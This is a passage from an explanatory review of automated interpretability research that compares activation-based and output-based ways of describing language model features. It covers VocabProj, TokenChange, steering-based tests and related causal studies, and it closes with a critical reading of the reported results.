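# Describing language model features by their effect on outputs

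## How features are described, from inputs and from outputs

Automated interpretability is a field of AI research in which one language model writes short, plain-English descriptions of the components inside another, typically something like "References to political events and milestones". Researchers use these descriptions to find the components behind a particular behaviour, and often to change that behaviour by setting a component's strength by hand, which is called steering. Most pipelines base the description on the texts that activate the component. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argued that such descriptions often miss how the component affects the model's output, and proposed two methods that start from the output instead. Like most research on this question, their work used small open models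 (GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1), so it is uncertain how far the findings hold for much larger ones.

### Features, layers and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It represents each token of the text as a vector of 768 numbers, which passes through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer), which works on one token's vector at a time. Both layers compute something from the vector and add the result back to it, so the vector is a running total of what the layers have contributed. Researchers call it the residual stream, a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,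 2021).

After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

What an MLP layer adds to the stream comes in small pieces. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the layer's output as a sum:

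MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. The layer multiplies x by the neuron's first vector, kᵢ, and passes the result through a simple function f to get the activation mᵢ, which is how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron then adds its second vector, vᵢ, to the stream in proportion to mᵢ. So separate vectors determine when a neuron fires and what effect it has.

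Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most are polysemantic, meaning they fire in several unrelated contexts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to get around this. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a list of many thousands. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used SAEs with fewer than 60 items active at once. Each item is a direction in the model's activations and, like a neuron, has an input side and an output side. The SAE's encoder computes how active the item is, and its decoder holds the vector that the item contributes to the sum. The word "feature" covers both neurons and SAE directions.

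One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied has 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons even without an SAE. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert describe 100 of those neurons by hand, which took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, one person would need about 27,500 hours to describe all the neurons.

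### MaxAct: describing a feature by what activates it

The standard automatic method, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call MaxAct, goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL.

They first ran a large body of text through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron fired at each token. The text was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, and for each neuron they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). (Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give 50,000 and 20 instead.) They then gave these excerpts to GPT-4, the explainer model, as a list of tokens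 with an activation beside each, and it wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common.

To score a description, the team gave it to another model, the simulator, along with excerpts that had not been used to write it. The simulator used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and a description that doesn't help scores around 0.

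Most descriptions scored badly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Polysemantic neurons explain some of the low scores, since no short phrase fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The prompt format also affected scores, at least with weaker explainer models. Lee and colleagues showed the excerpts as normal text followed by a list of the tokens with the strongest activations, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. This raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions but made no clear difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

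The choice of examples involves a trade-off that nobody seems to have eliminated. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer model that sees only the strongest-activating examples tends to write a specific description that fits those examples but not the feature's weaker activations. When they drew examples evenly from all levels of activation, some descriptions became too broad to be informative.

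To get better descriptions, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce have an explainer model write 25 candidates per neuron, each from a different selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating excerpts. They trained a simulator to score each candidate on fresh excerpts, and they keep the one with the highest score. For one Llama neuron, the candidates from an early version of the method included "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something", which scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The list scored higher, even though it doesn't sound like a concept, because the neuron was responding to spelling. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the human expert's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this variant MaxAct++.

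The approach is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into separate meanings. It starts from the texts that activate the neuron most and revises its descriptions according to how well they predict activation.

### What activations leave out

All of this work improves the description of when a feature fires, but features with the same firing pattern can have quite different effects. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might raise the chance that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might help the model keep count of sentences. MaxAct would give the same description in either case.

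Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so a description based on its inputs would be about bidding and rivalry. When the feature is active, it promotes words related to war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest a feature for war as a figure of speech in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

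MaxAct could in principle identify a feature's effect on outputs from its inputs alone. A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that promotes words of war ought to fire where such words are likely to come next, and a good enough explainer model could notice this. Paulo and colleagues accept that features can behave this way, and describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its inputs have no simple description except that a word about reputation is likely to follow. But to recognise this pattern from the inputs, the explainer model has to work out what the first model was about to predict, which means redoing much of its computation, and this gets harder as the model under study becomes more capable. When the explainer model is shown the output instead, it only has to notice that the words are about reputation.

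A second reason to look at outputs is that anyone who steers with a feature needs to know what will happen when they turn it up, and a correlation with past inputs is weak evidence about that. Bills and colleagues tried a score that involved the output. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation. Even the output-based score still tested a description of when the neuron fires.

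### VocabProj: reading the effect from the weights

The first of the two output methods, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes the vector that a feature adds to the residual stream and treats it as if it were the final vector, ready for the unembedding matrix:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

Here v_f is the feature's vector, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step the model applies just before it computes logits. The result w holds one score for each token in the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an explainer model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Their prompt warns that the list may contain noise, such as programming jargon, and asks for one sentence on the common theme.

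As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has three numbers instead of 768, the vocabulary has four tokens, and there is no LayerNorm. The feature's vector is v = (2, 1, 0).

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| war | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| battle | (1, 1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |
| bank | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| the | (−0.5, 0, 1) | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 |

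An explainer model that saw "war" and "battle" at the top would write something about armed conflict. When Geva and colleagues introduced this way of reading MLP neurons, they also worked out how the scores relate to the output probabilities. If a feature with activation m adds m times v to the stream, it multiplies each token's weight in the final distribution by e raised to the power of m times that token's score. If the four tokens start at 25% each, an activation of 1 raises "war" to 60% and "battle" to 36%, and lowers "bank" to 3% and "the" to under 1%.

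To test whether real vectors give such readable lists, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 neurons from GPT-2. The students could match 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The neurons' lists were therefore more readable than random ones, but most of their tokens matched no concept. The students had no context to go on and probably missed some patterns.

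Projecting an SAE feature requires choosing a vector and a matrix. The decoder vector is the natural choice because it is what the feature adds to the stream, whereas the encoder vector determines when the feature is active. The matrix can be the unembedding matrix or the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried the combinations and chose the decoder vector and the unembedding matrix, but their evidence for preferring the unembedding matrix is thin. They compared the variants using an input test, which checks whether sentences that fit the description activate the feature more than unrelated sentences do. This is an odd test for a method meant to describe outputs. On Gemma-2 2B, 41% of the descriptions passed with the unembedding matrix and 37% with the embedding matrix, and the confidence intervals overlapped on all three models they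 tried.

### TokenChange and the ensembles

The second method, TokenChange, intervenes in the running model to measure a feature's effect, whereas VocabProj calculates what the effect should be. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and record the logit of every vocabulary token at every position. Then they clamp the feature, fixing its activation at a chosen value whatever the text, and record the logits again. They average each vocabulary token's change over all prompts and positions, rank the tokens by this average, and give the explainer model the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

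If the feature acted directly on the output, the two methods would agree. In the toy case, clamping the feature from 0 to 4 would change the four logits by 14, 12, 2 and −4, which are four times the VocabProj values. In a real model, later layers respond to what the feature has added, and TokenChange includes their contribution too.

MaxAct covers causes and the other two methods cover effects, so it makes sense to combine them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this in three ways. Ensemble Raw puts the evidence from the methods into a single prompt, for instance the five most activating sentences followed by the VocabProj tokens, and the explainer model writes one description of what triggers the feature and what it then does. Ensemble Concat joins the methods' separate descriptions end to end. The third approach used a language model to summarise the separate descriptions into one, but it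 did worse than the other two. In their comparison, MaxAct was generally better at describing inputs, the two output methods were mostly better at describing effects, and combinations of all three usually did best.

### What the output methods can miss

VocabProj accounts for only the direct path from a feature to the output. Suppose the toy model also has a neuron in a later layer that fires whenever the feature does and adds (−2, 0, 3) to the stream. VocabProj still puts "war" on top with 3.5, because the feature's own vector has not changed. But the stream now receives (0, 1, 3) in total, and the logits change by 0.5 for "war", 1 for "battle", 3.5 for "bank" and 3 for "the", so TokenChange would report "bank". There is more room for such indirect effects when more layers come after a feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj captures effects worst in early layers and improves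 with depth.

TokenChange has its own weakness: it averages over about a thousand token positions in 32 prompts, and the clamp keeps the feature active even where it would normally be inactive. If a feature promotes war-related words only when the text is already about business, a random sample may contain few or no such positions, and the average will hide most of the effect.

Both methods depend on the vocabulary. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text has no words that name it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect their methods to struggle there. Of the two full-stop neurons, VocabProj might well identify the one that promotes capital letters, because many tokens start with a capital, but it would probably return a list of unrelated tokens for the one that counts sentences.

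Neither method distinguishes the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. The explainer model receives tokens from both ends of the list and writes one description, so a feature that pushes the model away from a topic can get the same description as one that pushes towards it. The problem is worse in Llama models, because their neurons can have negative as well as positive activations. A negative activation changes the sign of every score, so the toy feature would promote "the" and suppress "war". Someone who relied on the description "armed conflict" when steering with that feature could make the model write less about armed conflict.

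## The steering experiment and its results

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods by running two pass-or-fail tests on 12,160 features from four models and reporting the percentage of descriptions that passed. One was the input test. The other was an output test, which checks whether a description identifies the texts that the model writes when someone steers it with the feature.

### The input test

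The researchers give a feature's description to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, which writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated to the description. They run the sentences through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation on any token in each sentence. The description passes if the average for the first five is higher than for the other five.

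This rule is lenient because a single strongly activating sentence can be enough for a pass. How often a useless description passes by chance also depends on the type of feature. Most neurons are at least slightly active on almost any text, so a useless description would pass about half the time. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, and if it stays at zero for all ten sentences, the averages tie and the description fails, so a useless description would rarely pass. It therefore makes sense to compare methods on the same features, but not to compare neuron scores with SAE feature scores.

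### The output test

For the output test, the researchers clamp the feature at every token position and let the model continue each of three short prompts by up to 25 tokens: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:". They do this at four clamping values, which gives 12 texts, and produce 12 texts in the same way for each of two other randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, acts as the judge. It reads the description and the three sets of texts and has to pick the set that came from the described feature. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

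Features differ in scale, so a clamping value that barely affects one feature's output might turn another's into gibberish. To even this out, the researchers chose each feature's values by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities, which they measured with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) × ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with steering, q(t) is its probability without steering, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if steering changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. The researchers aimed for average KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 over the prompts, and found a positive and a negative clamping value for each. These divergences correspond to noticeable but moderate changes in the earlier toy model, where four tokens start at 25% each. A positive clamp with a KL divergence of 0.25 raises "war"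 to 46%, and one with 0.5 raises it to 57%.

One feature in the study had the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With a positive clamp, the model continued "We" with a passage about a public health emergency in the United States, and "I think" with a complaint about an invasion of worms in a barn. With a negative clamp, it wrote about films from the 1990s and about software users. A judge could easily match the description to the positive-clamp texts, but the negative-clamp texts, which make up the other half of the set, contain nothing that would help.

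Stronger steering would make the effect more obvious, but it makes the text worse. The researchers tried KL values of 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma-2 features and got similar scores, but the text deteriorated. For example, a feature for buying and downloading products made the model repeat the word "purchase". The researchers kept the lower values because the higher ones produced text that no longer reflected anything the model would plausibly write.

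### Which features they tested

The sample covers 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, taken from both the residual stream and the MLP layers. The remaining 2,560 are MLP neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers sampled every layer equally and at random, taking 40 features per SAE and 80 neurons, so early and late layers count equally.

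GPT-4o mini was also the explainer model. For the SAE features, the MaxAct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked whether these were comparable with their own by writing new MaxAct descriptions for 1,080 features. The new descriptions passed the input test 48% of the time and Neuronpedia's passed 46% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

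### Scores on the output test

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the output test, with 95% confidence intervals. Both ensembles combine all three methods.

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Ensemble Raw | Ensemble Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual SAE | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 54.9 ± 2.2 | 64.9 ± 2.1 | 66.9 ± 2.1 |
| Gemma-2, MLP SAE | 35.1 ± 2.1 | 37.2 ± 2.1 | 40.3 ± 2.2 | 48.7 ± 2.2 | 49.9 ± 2.2 |
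| Llama-3.1, residual SAE | 71.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 2.8 | 72.0 ± 2.6 | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 75.4 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1, MLP SAE | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 48.2 ± 2.9 | 53.1 ± 2.9 | 51.6 ± 2.9 | 55.5 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 45.8 ± 1.9 | 43.8 ± 1.9 | 41.8 ± 1.9 | 44.6 ± 1.9 |

The results for Gemma-2's residual features fit the paper's argument well. Both output methods beat MaxAct by more than the margin of error, and joining all three descriptions adds another ten points. If the judge recognised the right set for some features and guessed on the rest, a score of 49.2% means that it recognised the set for 24% of features. The equivalent figures are 35% for VocabProj and only 50% for Ensemble Concat, which gave the best descriptions.

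The results for Gemma-2's MLP features are much less encouraging. MaxAct's score of 35.1% is indistinguishable from guessing, and VocabProj's 37.2% is hardly better, with an interval that overlaps MaxAct's. TokenChange beats MaxAct, but after the same correction the judge recognised only about one feature in ten from TokenChange's descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features score lower because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make the features harder to steer with. This can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers already amplify each feature until it changes the next-token probabilities by a set amount.

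The results for Llama-3.1 Instruct's neurons are the best evidence that better input descriptions don't solve the problem. Transluce's refined method, MaxAct++, raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%. On the output test it scored 39%, about two points above ordinary MaxAct, a difference within the margin of error. VocabProj, which uses no text, scored 45.8% on the output test.

### Where the advantage disappears

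Gur-Arieh and colleagues overstate their results when they write that MaxAct does best on the input test and the output methods do best on the output test "across all models and feature types", often by as much as 15 to 30 points. On the residual features of Llama-3.1, MaxAct beat VocabProj by more than seven points on the output test, and the intervals don't overlap. TokenChange only matched MaxAct. On Llama's MLP SAE features, VocabProj scored 48.2% and MaxAct 49.6%. On GPT-2's residual features, MaxAct scored 44.1%, VocabProj 42.8% and TokenChange 43.4%, which are too close to separate.

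Across these six groups of features, VocabProj was clearly better than MaxAct at describing effects in two, clearly worse in one, and about equal in three. TokenChange was clearly better than MaxAct in three groups and clearly worse in none. The large margins in the summary come from the input test. On the output test, the largest lead either output method has over MaxAct in the table is about nine points.

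The team's blog post about the work, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, likewise reports that both output methods "consistently outperform MaxAct" on the output test. This fairly describes the results for Gemma-2's residual features and Llama's neurons, but not for the whole sample.

### Scores on the input test

The ranking reverses on the input test, where MaxAct leads the output methods for every group in the table. The confidence intervals range from ±1.3 to ±2.9 points.

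| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Ensemble Raw | Ensemble Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual SAE | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2, MLP SAE | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1, residual SAE | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1, MLP SAE | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 84.9 |

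MaxAct does modestly better than the output methods on Gemma-2's residual features, and on MLP SAE features it passes more than twice as often as either of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the output methods are often only slightly worse than MaxAct on this test, citing an ensemble of VocabProj and TokenChange that came within 3.5 points of MaxAct on Gemma-2's residual features. The same ensemble was 26 points behind on Gemma-2's MLP features and 34 behind on Llama's, so the example is closer to the best case than to the typical one.

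Evidence about outputs improved descriptions of inputs. When the explainer model saw VocabProj's tokens alongside the activating sentences, the input score for Gemma-2's residual features rose from 56.6% to 66.9%. This would make sense if features often fire on or near the words they promote, because the token list would then supply more words that activate the feature. Description length may also play a part. The researchers suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include at least one activating token.

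It is less clear whether adding activating sentences helps on the output test. Combining the raw evidence from VocabProj and TokenChange gave 63% on Gemma-2's residual features, and adding the activating sentences raised this to only 64.9%, within the margin of error. Most of the gain on that test came from combining the two output methods.

Ensemble Concat usually does best on the output test, but on the input test it falls 19 points below plain MaxAct for Gemma-2's MLP features. Two of its three parts describe outputs, so many of the sentences written from it probably don't trigger the feature. Ensemble Raw is the safer choice for someone who needs a description that does well on both tests. Neither ensemble is always best. On Llama's neurons, VocabProj alone had the highest output score and MaxAct++ had the highest input score.

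### What human readers found

The output scores depend on a language model's judgement, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three human annotators help validate the judge. In a separate evaluation, six annotators rated how well descriptions from three methods fitted the inputs and outputs of 100 features. VocabProj did worse than the researchers had expected.

This evaluation used only 100 features, so a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to settle the closer comparisons. The results still give some reason to doubt that VocabProj's descriptions are as good as its automatic scores on Gemma-2 suggest.

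The researchers also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both descriptions name much the same concept |
| Composition | 23% | They cover different aspects that make sense together |
| Abstraction | 23% | The output tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts |
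| Different | 13% | They have no clear connection |

A feature in layer 19 shows what composition means. MaxAct described it as "References to political events and milestones", while VocabProj's description was about days, weeks, weekends and months. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* reports that the words that activate the feature most include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "day", "week" and "year". The feature apparently fires on events and helps the model continue with a time, as in "election year" or "inauguration day", which links the two descriptions. Someone who had only the MaxAct description would expect steering to produce text about politics, but it would produce text about days, weeks and years.

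The abstraction group is harder to assess because telling a broader concept from a similar one takes judgement, and the 41% and 23% might shift with a different reader. In the published example, MaxAct described a feature as being about "bird species and wildlife activities", while VocabProj described it as being about birdwatching and ornithology, which is narrower if anything.

These shares also don't apply to features in general, because the researchers considered only descriptions that passed both tests. On Gemma-2's MLP features, MaxAct passes the output test about as often as a guess would. Excluding the failures probably removed many features whose input and output descriptions disagree, so the share of similar pairs among all features may well be lower than 41%.

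### Objections to the design

Each method has an advantage on the test that resembles its own evidence. The input test depends on activating texts, which MaxAct starts from, and the output test clamps the feature, as TokenChange does. In its blog post, the team calls it unsurprising that each method does best in its own category. The resemblance doesn't guarantee a win, as VocabProj's loss on Llama's residual features shows, but it makes the ranking alone weak evidence that one kind of description is more faithful. MaxAct's low absolute scores on the output test are more informative, because the judge only had to tell the feature from two random ones, so even a vague description of the right effect should often have passed.

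The judge's instructions may add to the advantage, because they direct it to look for texts in which the "literal words" or themes of the description occur more often, and not to make far-fetched connections. VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions come from lists of tokens that the feature promotes, so they are likely to contain words that steering produces. A correct description of a more abstract function, such as keeping count of sentences, would give the judge no words to match. The input test has a similar bias. Its prompt instructs Gemini to include the description's words and interpret them literally, which helps any description that repeats the words a feature activates on.

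GPT-4o mini both wrote the descriptions and judged the steered texts, and a model may more easily follow associations that it would make itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose it as the explainer to match existing public descriptions, and as the judge because a larger model would have been expensive to run on the long prompts. Using the same model for both tasks could have raised the scores overall, but it is less likely to explain the differences between methods, since GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions for all three.

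A more serious problem is that the test activates a feature in a way the model never does by itself. The event feature normally fires on a word such as "election" and makes "year" more likely afterwards. Clamping it at every position makes it promote words for time after every token. This is a reasonable test for someone who plans to steer this way, but it is less informative about the feature's role in ordinary text.

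The negative clamps are especially odd for SAE features, because activations in these SAEs can't go below zero, so half of the texts in each set come from a state that the feature can't normally be in. The negative clamps may also favour the output methods, because they can bring tokens that the feature suppresses into the text, and MaxAct descriptions aren't based on any evidence about those tokens. Rerunning the experiment with only positive clamps would show how much this matters.

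Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is "fairly noisy", and that the output methods and ensembles are sensitive to how the explainer model's prompt is worded. To compensate for the noise, they used thousands of features and several prompts. This makes the averages fairly precise, but the result for any single feature is still noisy, because a description has a one-in-three chance of passing by luck. The confidence intervals account only for the random choice of features. A different judge or differently worded instructions could move the scores by more than the intervals suggest, which matters most where the methods are only a few points apart.

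## Causal tests by other researchers

Researchers checked descriptions against a model's behaviour before Gur-Arieh and colleagues built their output test, and several groups have since done so with quite different methods. They have mostly found that a description of what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does. Studies from 2026 raise the harder problem that some features may have no single effect on the output to describe.

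### Swapping activations in GPT-2 XL

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the neuron descriptions that OpenAI had generated with GPT-4. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's announcement had put the number of such neurons at about 1,000. Geiger later also worked on the output test.

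The researchers first tested the descriptions on inputs. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. The neuron fired on 64% of them (the precision). The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and 50% of those fitted the description (the recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

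One neuron was described as firing on "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed days that didn't follow "on". Another, described as firing on small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on big ones. OpenAI's score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001", the score can catch the mistake only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001".

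Huang and colleagues tested effects with interchange interventions, which swap an activation from one prompt into another. They illustrate the idea with a neuron for years. The researcher first runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one and letting everything else run as usual. If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the model, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron may respond to years, but the model isn't using it for this task.

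The real tasks included naming a country's capital, converting miles to kilometres and putting a verb into the past tense. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough, so they swapped groups. They ranked neurons by how strongly GPT-4's descriptions tied them to a concept such as numbers or locations, swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted across 256 pairs of prompts. Neurons chosen by description worked about as well as the same number of neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there, choosing neurons by description worked much worse than a simpler method.

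That simpler method picked the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This complicates the case for output descriptions, because the simpler method was also based only on when neurons fire. The descriptions in GPT-2 XL may have done poorly largely because they were wrong about which inputs activate the neurons, rather than because they described inputs instead of outputs. The comparison isn't quite fair to the descriptions, though, since the simpler method had access to the test prompts and GPT-4 did not.

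### Output features and intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an "output feature" if it causes an easily described property of the model's output. One example is the "reputation" feature from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. A judge model that used the feature's input-based description to pick out activating texts scored only 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

They also proposed a score for descriptions of effects. It works as follows:

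1. Collect texts that activate the feature, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires.
2. Amplify the feature from that token on. For ten of the texts, show an explainer model the tokens whose probability rose most, and have it write a description.
3. For 30 other texts, let the model write up to eight more tokens, once with the feature amplified and once without.
4. Give each continuation to a scorer model, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and measure how likely the scorer finds the description as the next words.

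The intervention score is the average rise in the description's log-probability between the normal and the amplified text. If the scorer assigns "reputation" 2.7 times the probability after the amplified text, its log-probability rises by about 1. Paulo and colleagues compare scores only at a fixed KL divergence, because strong enough amplification makes the model produce the same tokens every time, and such output is easy to describe. Their prompts have an advantage over "I think" and "We", the prompts in the later output test, because amplification starts where the feature would have fired anyway.

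SAE features scored higher than features from an untrained SAE, and correct descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones, so the score does measure something real. In layer 32, features with high intervention scores tended to have slightly lower scores for their input-based descriptions. This correlation deserves little weight because it was weak and largely disappeared in early layers, where almost every feature had a low intervention score, and in layer 41, near the end of the model. The two scores also rate different descriptions, one written from inputs and one from outputs. The result does support the claim that many features with poor input descriptions have effects that are easy to describe, so a pipeline that discards features with low input scores will lose some of these features.

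### Choosing features to steer with

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) wanted to know which features are worth steering with. They gave every feature two scores that don't require a written description of it. Both scores start from the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's VocabProj list.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on that list. For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers amplify the feature. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

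P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. Because the vocabulary is large, the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that the model's next token comes from the top of the feature's list.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B shows the difference. Its VocabProj list is headed by forms of "primary". It also fires on that word, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately after "She saw a" gave a sentence about a teacher. Amplifying it strongly gave "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to mark the current word as "primary", and later layers then predict what usually comes next. MaxAct and VocabProj would give similar descriptions of this feature, and both would be wrong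 about what steering does. TokenChange would be more likely to predict the effect correctly, because it includes the response of later layers.

The list for the second feature, in layer 22, starts with forms of "hair". The feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With a well-chosen amount of amplification, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but with too much it repeated "hair".

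Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features typically had high input scores in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, while both scores tended to be low in between. Few features scored high on both. This makes sense because the model predicts the next token and a word seldom follows itself, so a feature that fired on "hair" and then promoted "hair" would rarely help. One exception fires on "contact", and steering with it makes the model write "lenses".

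The "input score" measures whether a feature's inputs match its VocabProj tokens, not whether the inputs are easy to describe, so the name is a little misleading. The event feature that fires on "election" and promotes "year" would probably score near zero, although its inputs form a clear group. Features with describable effects may therefore also have describable inputs, even though the two scores rarely coincide.

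When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no real difference. But the test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that the output score is based on.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a better check because a language model judges the text. The judge rates each text from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the target concept, how fluent it is and how well it relates to the instruction, and the harmonic mean of the three is the final score. AxBench had originally found SAE features to be among the worst ways to steer. Arad and colleagues reran its SAE test on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, with and without a minimum output score of 0.1:

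| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published figures. Relative to their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 but by only 1.2 in layer 31, where about three quarters of the reported gain was present before any filtering. They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's because they had drawn a new sample of instructions, or because a language model is an unstable judge.

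Filtering also discards features, and each feature in AxBench comes with a concept to steer towards. The filtered average therefore leaves out the concepts whose features failed, while the other methods were tested on all of them. A higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of the missing concepts. The results are still good evidence that quickly measuring a feature's effect helps to identify features that steer well. They are weaker evidence that SAEs now rival other methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about twice as high.

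### When the effect depends on strength

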